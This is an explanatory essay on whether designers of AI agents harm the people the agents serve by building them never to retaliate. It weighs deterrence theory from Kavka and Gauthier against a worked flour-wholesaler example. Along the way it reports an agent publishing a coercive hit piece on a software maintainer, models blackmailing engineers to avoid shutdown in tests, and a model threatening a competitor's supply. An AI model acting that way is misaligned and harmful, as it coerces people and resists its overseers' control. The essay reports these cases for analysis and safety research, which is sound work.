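# AI agents built never to retaliate: the cost in deterrence, and whether the person they serve is harmed or merely left unprotected

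## What a built-in refusal to retaliate is, and the argument about it

An AI agent is a program, usually running on a language model, that acts for someone by sending messages, placing orders, making payments and agreeing terms. The person or organisation it acts for is the principal. The counterparty is the other party to the deal, which may be a person, a firm or another AI agent. The designer is whoever sets the agent's dispositions through training, instructions or code, usually the company that developed the model and sometimes also the business that deploys it.

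A designer can build an agent so that it never retaliates against a counterparty and never threatens to. This protects other people from the agent, but it may also put the principal at a disadvantage, because a counterparty that knows about the restraint has less reason to deal fairly. The dispute is over whether the designer has harmed the principal or only left the principal without one kind of protection.

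Agents already buy and sell. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, had one of them run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, buying stock from wholesalers, as Anthropic's *Project Vend* recounts. The test in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* has an agent manage a simulated vending business for a simulated year, in which some suppliers are adversarial and some deliveries fail. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, study a market where consumers and merchants both leave the haggling to agents. And Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, mentions Claude negotiating for one person against an AI agent that represents another. (Anthropic uses "principal" more widely, for the company itself and for businesses that build on its models as well as for users.)

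### Mira and the flour wholesaler

Suppose that Mira runs a bakery and an AI agent does her purchasing. The agent orders flour from a wholesaler, who can deliver less than Mira paid for. Short delivery gains the wholesaler $1,000 and costs Mira $1,500. The two businesses also run a joint promotion, and Mira's agent could answer a short delivery by cancelling it. That would cost the wholesaler $4,000 and Mira $500. Measured against a full delivery with the promotion in place, the outcomes are these:

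| | Wholesaler | Mira |
|---|---|---|
| Full delivery, promotion continues | $0 | $0 |
| Short delivery, promotion continues | +$1,000 | −$1,500 |
| Short delivery, agent cancels promotion | −$3,000 | −$2,000 |

A wholesaler does better to deliver in full if it is sure the agent will cancel over a short delivery, and to deliver short if it is sure the agent won't. But once the flour is missing, cancelling leaves Mira $500 worse off.

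Retaliation means imposing a cost on someone because they wronged you, beyond what it takes to stop or repair the wrong. Cancelling the promotion fits this definition because it doesn't recover any flour. Retaliation can be lawful, and we assume here that the agreement lets either side withdraw.

Other responses may hurt the wholesaler just as much without being retaliation. The agent can weigh each delivery before signing for it, which is self-defence. Anthropic allows something similar when it says Claude can treat another agent with suspicion once that agent is clearly adversarial. Mira's agent can also withhold payment for the missing sacks, or Mira can sue for her $1,500, and both repair the loss. Or the agent can buy flour elsewhere. The wholesaler then loses a customer, but the purpose is to avoid the next short delivery, and Mira would have the same reason to leave if the wholesaler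 lost nothing. Leaving is the hardest of these responses to distinguish from retaliation. An agent that cancelled the promotion because it no longer expected any flour for it would be leaving a bad deal. In Mira's case the promotion is sound, and the only reason to cancel is to punish the wholesaler.

The figures are based on the assumption that the gentler remedies are inadequate, for instance because proving the shortage would cost more than the flour is worth. If a court would reliably make the wholesaler pay Mira back, she would have little need to retaliate.

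A threat is a statement that one will make the other party worse off unless it complies. Mira's agent makes one if it writes that the promotion will end unless the next delivery is complete. A letter announcing a lawsuit over the missing flour is also conditional, but it announces enforcement of the contract, which a ban on retaliation still allows. An agent can also punish without threatening. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) found that two Claude models almost never threatened in their messages during its tests, yet each used a punitive tool in about a quarter of transcripts.

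How an agent responds to other people's threats is also a separate matter. An agent that threatens nobody may still hold firm when a wholesaler threatens to stop deliveries unless it gets a higher price. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) deals with agents that face threats. One of its prompts instructs a model acting for the target to ignore threats that are not credible and give in to those that are likely to be carried out and would do overwhelming harm. A designer could use such a rule with or without a ban on making threats.

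### A single act of restraint and a fixed disposition

Any agent may let one offence pass. After this week's short delivery, Mira's agent might weigh the $500 against what cancelling the promotion would achieve, and decide not to cancel. The wholesaler learns little from that, because the agent may decide differently next month.

A non-retaliation policy is a disposition, fixed before any dispute arises, never to retaliate or threaten to. It covers every future dispute, including those in which retaliation would have been worthwhile, and the wholesaler can plan around it. Anthropic lists predictability among the advantages of clear rules over case-by-case judgment, though it generally prefers judgment and warns that rules can turn out badly in situations nobody foresaw. The predictability of a rule against retaliation is part of the difficulty, because counterparties can predict the agent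 as well as its designer can. The philosopher Gregory Kavka's work on deterrent intentions gives one reason to assess the adoption of a disposition separately from the acts it later produces.

Deterrence means preventing an act by making the other party expect to be worse off if they do it. The deterrence cost of a non-retaliation policy is the extra loss a principal suffers because counterparties no longer expect retaliation. Exploitation here means that a counterparty takes advantage of the principal because it expects no retaliation. If the wholesaler would have delivered in full for fear of losing the promotion, but now delivers short, the deterrence cost to Mira is $1,500. If the wholesaler would have delivered short anyway, the policy did not cause the shortfall, so the deterrence cost is zero, and the policy saves Mira the $500 that cancelling would have cost her.

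### Why designers want such a disposition

In February 2026 an AI agent publicly attacked Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the widely used Python plotting library matplotlib, for turning down its work. Shambaugh describes the incident in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent, called MJ Rathbun, had proposed a change to the library's code. Shambaugh closed the proposal because the project requires a human who understands the change to take responsibility for any new code. The agent then searched through Shambaugh's contributions and personal information and published a blog post that accused him of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy and included some made-up details. It later apologised, and continued to propose code changes to other projects.

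It is uncertain how far a human directed the attack. The agent's operator came forward anonymously and denied ordering the post or reading it beforehand. In a follow-up, Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent acted autonomously, 20% that the operator directed it and 5% that a human was posing as an AI. The operator also released the file of plain-English instructions that defined the agent's personality. It includes the line "Don't stand down", but no order to attack anyone and none of the usual tricks for getting round a model's safety training. The agent could edit this file itself, and the operator did not know when that line was added.

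*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes the post as an attempt to coerce the maintainer into reversing the decision, and treats the incident as a real-world warning sign. The incident also shows how retaliation can go wrong. An agent that punishes wrongs must first recognise them, and this one mistook a routine refusal for an offence. The project had set the task aside for newcomers to learn on, and its maintainers later decided that the change was not worth making in any case. The attack still had some effect, as Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he had seen took the agent's side. A working non-retaliation policy would have stopped this post, but it would also have stopped a justified one.

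Anthropic's work on blackmail gives an idea of how a designer instils restraint. In 2025 the company described fictional test scenarios in which models from several developers blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time, while models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards have never done so in this test.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give the details in a longer technical version, *Teaching Claude Why*. The researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant, tempted in much the same way as in the tests, passed up the unethical option. Surprisingly, this only reduced the average rate of misconduct across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the sample answers also included reasoning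 about ethics and values. The researchers then matched that result with a far smaller set of conversations, in which a user describes an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. The assistant faces no temptation in those conversations, but training on them still reduced misconduct when a test gave the model both a motive and the means.

A designer can in this sense settle an agent's conduct before any dispute begins. This falls well short of a complete non-retaliation policy, and an agent that never retaliates or threatens in any setting is so far an idealisation. Blackmail to avoid a shutdown differs greatly from cancelling a promotion over missing flour, and good results on one do not guarantee good results on the other. Anthropic says that its auditing cannot yet rule out catastrophic autonomous action by its models. Commercial pressure may also bring out conduct that the blackmail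 test does not measure. In a simulated vending competition described in *Andon Labs*, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer and then threatened to cut off its supply in order to dictate its prices. The instructions for that simulation said that only the most profitable agents would keep running.

### The argument that the designer does the harm

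To do harm is to cause it, and to allow harm is to fail to prevent it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives two examples. In the first, someone does harm by pushing a man's head under water, which kills him. In the second, a man who cannot swim is in deep water, and someone who could save him allows harm by not doing so.

Neither intention nor certainty settles whether someone has harmed a person or merely left them unprotected. A driver who runs someone over without noticing has still killed them, and so has a poisoner whose poison had a 20% chance of failing. Designers may therefore be harming Mira even though they do not want her to lose money and cannot be sure that she will.

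The classification matters because many philosophers hold that doing harm needs a much stronger justification than allowing it. Consequentialists, who judge conduct by its results, disagree. They hold that the size of Mira's loss matters, and that it makes no further difference whether the designer inflicted the loss or allowed it.

At first sight Mira's designer is on the allowing side. The wholesaler kept back the flour, and her agent merely did nothing about it. The argument to the contrary has five premises:

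1. The designer chooses the agent's disposition never to retaliate, and does so before any dispute arises.
2. Once counterparties know of this disposition, it weakens deterrence.
3. Some counterparties exploit the principal as a result.
4. The principal's loss traces to the designer's choice, and not only to the agent's omission during the dispute.
5. The counterparty's own choice to exploit the principal does not cut the link between the designer's choice and the loss.

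Therefore the designer does this harm to the principal and does not merely allow it.

No author appears to have published the whole argument. The philosophy of deterrence, game theory, research on AI agents and the literature on doing and allowing harm each supply a part, mostly without referring to one another. Rejecting any of the first three premises means denying that the policy causes a loss or that the designer chose it. Someone who accepts those three but rejects the fourth or fifth can grant that Mira is $1,500 worse off because of the policy and still say that the designer only allowed the loss. Even if the conclusion is true, the designer may not have acted wrongly, because a person can be justified in doing harm.

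Differences between developers' models provide some evidence for the first premise. *Coercion and deception in AI to AI management* tested AI agents that each managed another agent that would not comply. Anthropic's models did not escalate to threats, and every other developer's model did. This suggests that a developer's decisions shape the disposition, whether or not the developer made them with threats in mind. The Rathbun agent is a harder case. If it rewrote its own instructions until they favoured a fight, nobody chose that result, and the operator can be blamed for carelessness at most.

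The second premise depends on what counterparties know. A wholesaler who has never heard of the policy still fears losing the promotion, so Mira loses nothing. Wholesalers could learn of the policy from a developer's published guidelines or from repeated dealings, and where many businesses use the same model, what one supplier learns about it may work against all of them. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *The Poisoned Apple Effect*, find that merely widening the range of AI delegates available to the parties can drastically shift the payoffs in bargaining. This gives a general reason to expect the choice of agent to matter, but it does not isolate the effect of willingness to retaliate.

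A counterparty may know of a weakness without using it, so the argument needs a separate premise that it will exploit the weakness. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that deal with one another across organisations, describes "policy exploitation", in which an agent identifies a flaw in the counterparty's agent and builds a strategy around it. The stronger agent is better placed to do this. For example, a wholesaler's agent might try one slightly short delivery, see no reaction and make the next one shorter. How often counterparties behave like this is a question for experiments.

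The fourth premise depends on timing. By the time Mira's agent could cancel the promotion, the flour is already missing, and cancelling would not recover any of the $1,500. The agent's restraint during the dispute saves Mira $500. She might have avoided the loss if the wholesaler had expected to lose the promotion, but the designer had ruled that out long before. So if anything on her side of the deal explains the loss, it is the designer's earlier choice, though a choice can explain a loss without inflicting it. A designer who removes a protection Mira had may be in a different position from one who never supplied it. The distinction also needs care when it is applied to machines instead of people. *The New Trolley Problem* (2023) argues that significant differences between human cases and driverless cars affect both how the distinction applies and how much it matters morally.

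The fifth premise raises the question of the wholesaler's responsibility. Nobody forced the wholesaler to deliver short, and when a burglar walks through an unlocked door, most people blame the burglar before the householder's locksmith. The premise does not excuse the wholesaler, because it requires only that two parties can both have done the same harm, the wholesaler by keeping back the flour and the developer by building an agent that made this safe to do.

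## Why adopting a disposition is an act of its own

The argument assumes that Mira's designer chooses the agent's refusal to retaliate before any dispute. One might reply that there is nothing to choose yet, because a policy is just a series of future decisions. On this view, the only real act or omission comes when the flour is missing and the agent leaves the promotion running.

Philosophers who wrote about nuclear weapons in the 1970s and 1980s faced a similar question. A government's threat to retaliate may prevent a war, in which case the intention to retaliate has an effect even though the government never acts on it.

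### Kavka's paradoxes

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, describes a nation that can reliably prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening a nuclear response. If the attack came anyway, responding would punish the leaders who ordered it, but it would also kill many millions of innocent civilians. Kavka calls this a Special Deterrent Situation and gives it four conditions:

1. To prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence, the defender probably has to intend to impose a harmful sanction on innocent people if the offence occurs.
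2. This intention would very probably deter the offence.
3. The offence and the sanction would both do very great harm, and the sanction would do about as much as the offence, or less.
4. If the offence occurred, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to impose the sanction.

The first condition excludes cases where a bluff would work. A defender can usually pretend to have the intention, so Kavka expects few real situations to qualify. But a nation may fear that spies or leaks would expose the pretence. Kavka later loosened the third condition in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987). The harms must still be very large, but it is enough that weighing them by their probabilities strongly favours having the intention.

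Kavka then assumes that when enormous harm and serious injustice are at stake, one should do whatever has the best expected results, provided the risk of doing something inherently evil is small at most. Forming the intention to retaliate passes this test, because it will probably prevent the catastrophe and will probably never lead to any retaliation. So it is right to form the intention, even though the fourth condition makes it wrong to carry it out. Kavka's first paradox is that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out.

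The result contradicts what Kavka calls the Wrongful Intentions Principle, that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. The principle seems obvious because most intentions matter only through the acts they lead to. But some have autonomous effects, which occur whether or not anyone carries the intention out. For example, an intention can change what other people do. A deterrent intention is meant to work entirely through such effects, and if it succeeds, the occasion to retaliate never arises.

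A deliberately formed intention is part of two acts. It completes the act of forming it, which Kavka calls the formation-act, and begins the intended act. One of these acts can be justified even when the other is not. A small country may deter a larger one from invading if it is disposed to resist whatever the losses. Acquiring that disposition may serve the country well even if acting on it would be suicidal.

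Kavka argues that a rational and morally good person cannot simply decide to have an intention to retaliate, because they know they will have conclusive reasons not to act on it. They would have to start a process, such as a re-education programme, in the hope that it changes their values enough that they would retaliate. This leads to another paradox, that it can be right for a good person to try to corrupt themselves.

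Kavka also describes a variant in which the defender is already partly corrupt and does intend to retaliate. In certain situations it would be wrong for this defender to reform, because reform would destroy the intention that prevents the offence. This is the closest of Kavka's cases to that of a designer who makes an agent gentler.

A defender whose threats nobody believes can also delegate retaliation to what Kavka calls a "retaliation-agent". Writers on strategy had already considered using people known to be eager to punish the offence, or machines programmed to retaliate automatically. Kavka adds that the agent could be the defender's own future self, after re-education.

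### Installing a refusal to retaliate

Suppose Mira's agent used to cancel promotions over short deliveries, and the wholesaler knew this and delivered in full. Her agent was then a retaliation-agent in a small way. The developer releases and announces an update that makes the agent never retaliate. The wholesaler reads the announcement and sends fewer sacks the following week.

The update led the wholesaler to make that decision before there had been any offence for the agent to let pass. This is an autonomous effect, though it comes from a refusal to retaliate instead of an intention to retaliate.

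Someone who looked only at the agent's conduct during the dispute would count the $500 its restraint saves Mira but miss the $1,500 the update costs her. A known refusal to retaliate can help cause the disputes in which the agent then shows restraint, whereas an intention to retaliate, if it deters, prevents the dispute in which the agent would have acted on it.

This depends on what the wholesaler would otherwise have expected. Kavka's 1987 book discusses a nation that has nuclear weapons but puts off deciding whether it would use them. Such a nation may still deter attacks. Lewis's *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984) likewise points out that an enemy cannot be sure what the owners of an arsenal would do when angered. An agent with no settled policy on retaliation may protect Mira a little in the same way, as long as the wholesaler cannot rule out that it will cancel, whereas a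 known policy of never retaliating removes that doubt.

But the update makes a difference only if counterparties previously thought the agent might retaliate, perhaps because the parties expected to deal again or because the agent was hard to predict. In a single deal, an agent that always did what was best for Mira at that moment would never cancel, and a wholesaler who understood this would deliver short with or without a policy against retaliation.

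Given such a starting point, the reply that there is nothing yet to choose fails. Releasing the update is a choice made on a particular date, with its own consequences. That choice was not necessarily wrong. Kavka's claim that reform can be wrong depends on catastrophic stakes, whereas the stakes here are $1,500 worth of flour. Mira's case also lacks the moral conflict in Kavka's, since cancelling would only be expensive and the sanction would fall on the wholesaler rather than on innocent people. The closer parallel is a paradox about rationality that Kavka's book discusses alongside the moral one, in which a person benefits from forming an intention but would not benefit from carrying it out.

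Choosing in advance that an agent will never retaliate does not by itself settle whether the developer has done harm or merely allowed it. Kavka imagines a good person who refuses to corrupt themselves and, in his words, "allows the disastrous offense to occur". He does not say whether a defender who reforms, and so loses an intention that was deterring the offence, also merely allows it. A developer who never gave the agent a willingness to retaliate is like the person who refuses, while one who trained that willingness away is like the defender who reforms.

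### Whether the intention and the act can be judged apart

Kavka judges forming an intention separately from carrying it out. Some critics argue that whether it is right to form an intention depends on whether it would be right to act on it, while others argue that the rightness of the act depends on whether it was right to form the intention.

On the first of these views, if retaliating would be wrong, then intending to retaliate is wrong too, however much good the intention does. The philosopher Anthony Kenny argued against nuclear deterrence on this ground. James Sterba, another critic, gave the example of a gunman who sincerely threatens to shoot you unless you hand over your money. The gunman expects the threat to work and hopes not to shoot, but the intention is still wrong. Kavka replies that the example leaves out what justifies deterrence. If you had stolen the money from the gunman,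 and he needed it for an emergency operation to save a child's life, it would no longer be clear that forming the intention was wrong. Kavka concludes that the Wrongful Intentions Principle holds for ordinary intentions, but not for those whose good autonomous effects outweigh the bad effects of carrying them out.

Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, also condemns the nuclear threat, but argues that bombing civilians is wrong because threatening them is wrong, whereas Kenny argues the reverse. For Dworkin, anyone who makes a threat must be able to justify it to the people it puts at risk. A defender can justify a threat to an attacker, because the right of self-defence covers threats as well as force, but cannot justify one to civilians on the attacker's side.

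These objections support leaving wrongful forms of retaliation out of an agent's design. It would be wrong for an agent to answer a short delivery by publicly attacking the wholesaler's staff, and a critic like Kenny would say that nobody should build an agent to do so, even if fear of such attacks kept every wholesaler honest. Neither objection applies to a willingness to cancel a promotion, which the agreement allows and which affects only the wholesaler. Dworkin also accepts the claim on which the first premise depends, since he treats forming an intention as "an act of the agent, although indeed a mental act". He would judge that act by its effects on other people as well as by the kind of intention formed.

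The innocence of an omission does not show that committing oneself to it in advance is innocent too. Letting the promotion run is innocent, and even saves Mira money, but the commitment to let it run has already changed what the wholesaler does. Someone who denies that Mira's designer has done anything significant might appeal to the companion principle that a commitment is innocent if the omission is, but that principle, like the original, leaves out these autonomous effects.

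The philosopher David Gauthier argued that if it is rational to intend to retaliate, it is rational to retaliate. *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh 1991) reconstructs the reasoning of his 1984 article on deterrence. Forming the intention to retaliate has the best expected results, so it is rational to form it. Nobody can rationally intend an irrational act, so retaliating must be rational too, even when deterrence has failed and retaliation can only add to the damage.

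Mark Vorobej objected that the best disposition to have changes after an attack. A willingness to retaliate may prevent the attack, but once it has happened that willingness can only cause more harm, so a person who follows the best available disposition should drop it. MacIntosh finds this objection compelling. It gives a wholesaler reason to suspect that Mira's agent won't carry out a threat if doing so would hurt Mira. A promise of restraint arouses less suspicion, because restraint is usually less damaging to her once the harm has happened.

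Gauthier changed his position in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), arguing that it is rational to carry out a commitment only if doing so leaves one at least as well off as if one had made no commitment. In his example, a farmer assures a neighbour of help with the neighbour's harvest in return for help with the farmer's own. Keeping the assurance takes some work, but the farmer still ends up better off than if each had harvested alone. But if Mira's agent threatens to cancel, fails to stop the short delivery and then cancels, Mira loses $2,000, compared with $1,500 if the agent had never made the threat. A rational agent would foresee this, so it could not sincerely make the threat. Gauthier accepted that this undercut his earlier defence of deterrence.

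Gauthier made an exception for policies. A firm might have a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices. Some of this retaliation will lose money, but if the firm is still better off than it would be without the policy, it is rational to retaliate even in those cases. Suppose that Mira's agent buys from ten wholesalers on the same terms, and that all ten would deliver short if they expected no retaliation. A policy of cancelling the promotion after a short delivery deters nine of them. Mira then loses $2,000 over the tenth delivery, instead of $15,000 over all ten. By Gauthier's test, the agent should cancel the tenth promotion, even though Mira loses $500 more in that dispute as a result.

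Gauthier's one limit is that a rational policy cannot include a threat so extreme that carrying it out would lose more than the whole policy gains. A threat to retaliate against a supplier for a short delivery is well within that limit. So under the revised theory, the policy is the main thing to assess in ordinary commerce, and a developer sets a policy when it trains an agent for thousands of deals.

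Kavka and Lewis both deny that if it is rational to intend an act, it must be rational to perform it. In Kavka's best-known example, a billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, sincerely intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin causes a day of sickness. The money arrives in the morning, so by the afternoon there is nothing to gain by drinking. Kavka concludes that it may be rational to form the intention and irrational to act on it. In his 1994 article, Gauthier accepts the opposite conclusion, that a rational person would drink.

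Lewis judges each act on its merits and sees no need to choose a direction: "To form an intention today is one thing. To retaliate tomorrow is something else." He thinks people can also be a mixture of good and bad, so those who stand ready to retaliate may be both benefactors of their country and prepared to commit a massacre. He nevertheless thinks the paradox has nothing to do with actual nuclear deterrence, because no commander could know after a real attack that a counterattack would be useless, and so none would need to intend a useless one. Mira's agent may be similarly uncertain whether cancelling would bring better deliveries later. That uncertainty would make the paradox less sharp in her case, but the update in one month would still be separate from the dispute in the next.

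MacIntosh (2013) argues in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* that if an agent would benefit from having an intention that its present aims cannot support, the rational course is to change those aims first. Someone who needs others to trust their word should come to care more about keeping promises than about their original goals, so that keeping a promise serves what they care about. On this account, the important choice comes before the intention is formed, when someone settles what the agent will value. A person may find it hard to change their own values at will, but developers already try to change their models' values through training.

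Kavka, Gauthier and MacIntosh disagree mainly about whether the later retaliation is rational. None of them denies that acquiring the disposition beforehand is a step one can assess, so the first premise is well supported on that point.

### Tendencies that nobody intended

A harder objection is that all this concerns human intentions. A language model trained on many examples may have only a tendency to respond in certain ways, and nobody has shown that such a tendency is an intention. Kavka himself says that an automatic retaliation device "has no intentions at all". Whoever sets it up intends to prevent the offence, and at most intends to risk starting a physical process that may end in retaliation.

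The objection therefore changes whose intention matters, but not the effect on the counterparty. Deterrence depends on what a potential wrongdoer believes will happen, as Kavka noted in his 1978 paper. A wholesaler who is sure the promotion will continue has the same incentive to deliver less than was ordered, whether the agent intends to continue it or will do so without intending to.

MacIntosh considers treating dispositions as habits or reflexes that cause behaviour whatever the person wants at the time. A person could then arrange for something they could not directly intend. For example, someone who could never bring themselves to retaliate after an attack might still start a machine beforehand that will. But MacIntosh doubts that the machine's later response is an action anyone freely chooses at the time. If Mira's agent is like this, the last real choice on her side was the one that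 gave the agent its disposition, and its restraint during the dispute is not a new choice.

Kavka's account of self-corruption also closely resembles training. A person who wants a new disposition cannot acquire it just by deciding to. They have to start a causal process and hope that it changes them, like a lazy but ambitious student who enrols at a fine college hoping to pick up the habits of harder-working classmates. The student may stay lazy, but enrolling is still a deliberate act, and so is starting a training run whose results the developer cannot fully predict.

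A developer's intentions are a separate matter. Dworkin compares two imaginary shields against nuclear missiles. One deflects missiles onto the attacker's cities, and its owner relies on the danger to those cities as a deterrent. The other sends missiles back to their launch sites, which may be near a city. If the attacker moved all the launch sites into the desert, the second shield's owner would have no reason to change anything, whereas the first shield's owner needs the cities to stay in danger. Dworkin takes this to show that the second owner foresees a risk to civilians without intending it.

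A developer who builds a non-retaliating agent is like the second owner. If every wholesaler became honest, the developer would have no reason to change the policy, because it works without Mira being exposed. Her loss is a side effect that the developer may foresee. This affects how much blame the developer deserves, but installing the policy is still something the developer did.

The developer may not have chosen the disposition at all. Training a model on one kind of conversation can change how it acts in quite different situations, as it did in the blackmail experiments. The researchers wanted that effect, but another developer could train a model to be polite and patient with customers and find that it has also stopped standing up to suppliers.

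If a developer discovers before release that its model never retaliates and leaves it that way, the developer has still made a choice, though a less direct one. Lewis remarks that deliberate self-corruption is an artificial idea, and that people are more likely to acquire a useful vice by slacking off in self-improvement. A tendency that someone notices and decides to keep is partly their own doing. Similarly, a business that tests several agents and picks the gentlest for its customers has chosen a disposition it did nothing to produce.

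Responsibility is harder to assign in a large company, where many people each control part of the training and perhaps none of them had retaliation in mind. Kavka argues that a nation can intend to retaliate even if none of its members does. Each may secretly oppose retaliation, wrongly believe that the others favour it, and go along under pressure. He suggests that a group intends something if it has the means, has a plan for using them, and would probably carry out the plan.

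A developer probably meets these conditions if its published guidelines forbid threats and retaliation and its models follow them, whatever its individual employees think. A developer whose models turned out meek by accident does not, because it had no plan. Kavka offers the conditions only as sufficient, so a group that fails them may still have had an intention. But failing them gives a developer a good reason to deny that it had one.

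If nobody planned or noticed the tendency, the first premise is false as stated, because the developer chose to train and release a model but did not choose a refusal to retaliate. Something the developer did still gave the agent this disposition. Since people can do harm without knowing it, this weaker premise may be enough for the rest of the argument, though it supports less blame. The developer's ignorance ends once customers report that suppliers are taking advantage of the agent. If the developer keeps offering the same version after that, it has chosen to keep the disposition.

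## How much protection a known refusal to retaliate gives up

The second premise is that a refusal to retaliate weakens deterrence once counterparties know of it. We can use Mira's figures to calculate by how much. Depending on the circumstances, the policy may save her a little money or cost her almost the full value of the missing flour.

### When it pays to deliver short

Let g be the wholesaler's $1,000 gain from a short delivery, R the $4,000 it loses if Mira's agent cancels the promotion, and q the wholesaler's estimate of the chance that the agent will cancel. A wholesaler that cares only about money delivers short when g is greater than qR, which here means when q is below 0.25.

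So Mira doesn't need an agent that is certain to retaliate. If the wholesaler sees a 30% chance of losing the promotion, a short delivery costs it $1,200 on average and gains it only $1,000. Lowering its estimate from 90% to 30% doesn't change what it does, and neither does lowering it from 20% to zero, because at 20% it was already delivering short. The policy weakens Mira's protection only if it lowers the estimate from above the break-even threshold to below it. Brams and Kilgour, in *Optimal Deterrence*, mention a similar threshold for two nuclear powers. If one side has seized an advantage, the other can restore mutual restraint by threatening the outcome that is worst for both, as long as it is likely enough to carry out the threat.

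Suppose that in 5% of seasons some sacks also go missing on the road by accident. The wholesaler gains nothing from these losses, and Mira's agent cannot tell them from cheating. An honest wholesaler then has a 0.05q chance of losing the promotion. Cheating raises that chance to q, so it adds only 0.95qR to the wholesaler's expected punishment. The threshold becomes g/(0.95R), or about 0.263.

Polinsky and Shavell (2008) give the general rule in *law, public enforcement of*, a survey of the economics of law enforcement. People break a law when their gain is greater than the difference between the fine they expect if they break it and the fine they expect if they don't. Wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals both narrow that difference. If Mira's agent never punished an accident but overlooked one real short delivery in 20, the threshold would again be 0.263. Mira would still rather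 overlook a real short delivery than punish an accident, because each mistaken cancellation costs her $500.

If the wholesaler knows that the agent always cancels, it delivers short only by accident. These accidents cost Mira an average of 0.05 × ($1,500 + $500) = $100 a season, and they cost the wholesaler, which has done nothing wrong, $200. If the wholesaler knows that the agent never cancels, it delivers short every season and Mira loses $1,500. Losing deterrence therefore costs Mira $1,400 a season, after subtracting the $25 she saves by not cancelling over accidents.

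This assumes a wholesaler that cheats whenever cheating pays. Plenty of businesses would deliver in full even to a customer who could do nothing about a shortage, and with an honest wholesaler the policy saves Mira $25 a season. But the losses from a dishonest wholesaler are so much larger that the policy costs Mira money on average if more than about 1.8% of wholesalers would take advantage of a customer known not to retaliate.

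### When the wholesaler cannot tell agents apart

The wholesaler may not know which kind of agent Mira has, only what share of bakeries' agents retaliate. It then uses that share as its estimate of q. If the share is above 26.3%, the wholesaler delivers in full to everybody, and an agent that would never cancel loses Mira only $75 a season, the average cost of the accidents. Other bakeries' willingness to retaliate protects her without her contributing to it.

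| Mira's agent | What the wholesaler does | Mira's average loss per season |
|---|---|---|
| Always cancels, and the wholesaler knows it | Delivers in full | $100 |
| Never cancels, but the wholesaler cannot tell and over 26.3% of agents retaliate | Delivers in full | $75 |
| Never cancels, and the wholesaler knows it | Delivers short | $1,500 |

Car theft provides evidence that visibility matters in this way. Lojack is a small radio transmitter, hidden in a car, that lets the police track the car if someone steals it. In the United States, thieves could not tell which cars had one. *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, by the economists Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt, found that every three devices installed in central cities prevented about one theft a year, according to *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary from the National Bureau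 of Economic Research. The owners who bought the device received less than a tenth of the total benefit, and almost all the rest came from the general fall in thefts.

In Mexico, Ford fitted Lojack to certain models in four states, and its dealers advertised which ones. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, estimates that the risk of theft for those cars fell by 48%, or about 119 thefts a year. But thefts rose by about 22 a year in states without the system, mostly among the same models. Thieves who could identify the protected cars had some reason to steal unprotected ones instead.

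*Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, an earlier working paper (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008), has a finding that fits the idea of a threshold. Only about 40% of the equipped models still had Lojack coverage at three years old, yet thieves avoided them about as much as new ones. A tracker recovers property and helps catch the thief, so it is not retaliation by the owner. The comparison with Mira's case is limited to the effect of being able, or unable, to tell who has protection.

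The protection Mira gets from hiding her agent's policy may not last. If sacks go missing by accident and the promotion continues, the wholesaler learns that her agent does not retaliate. At a 5% accident rate, this takes 20 seasons on average. The wholesaler may also test the agent by delivering short on purpose. Suppose it expects to supply Mira for ten seasons, and leave accidents aside. If the agent never cancels, the wholesaler can gain $10,000 over the ten seasons. If the agent does cancel, the wholesaler loses $3,000 that season and goes back to delivering in full. The test is worth making unless more than about 77% of agents retaliate. Hiding the policy therefore works best with counterparties who deal with an agent once and don't tell each other what they learn.

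### When one developer supplies many agents

The number of agents with the policy also matters. Suppose 40 of 100 bakeries have agents that retaliate, and wholesalers cannot tell which ones. If one of the 40 switches to a non-retaliating agent, 39% of the bakeries still have agents that retaliate. Wholesalers keep delivering in full, and the bakery that switched saves $25 a season.

But suppose a single developer supplies 20 of the 40 and updates them all at once. The share that retaliates falls to 20%, and wholesalers start delivering short to everybody. Each bakery with an updated agent now loses $1,500 a season instead of $100. The 20 bakeries whose agents still retaliate lose even more, $2,000, at least until they find a way to show wholesalers what their agents will do. Losses also rise from $75 to $1,500 for the other 60 bakeries, which never had a retaliating agent and are not the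 developer's customers.

A policy of never retaliating may do harm when a developer applies it to every customer, even if it would be harmless for any one of them, because the developer's choice can determine what wholesalers expect, while a single bakery's choice has almost no effect. Publishing the policy makes matters worse for the developer's own customers, since a wholesaler that can find out which model a bakery uses can judge that bakery by the model's policy instead of by how bakeries behave on average.

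A principal whose agent will retaliate benefits when others know it. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to allow a nuclear response even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) points out that keeping the system secret would defeat its purpose if it was meant to deter. Secrecy is better for a principal whose agent never retaliates, so Mira would prefer that wholesalers never hear of the policy, though the public may have good reasons to want developers to disclose how their agents behave.

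### Choosing an agent with different motives

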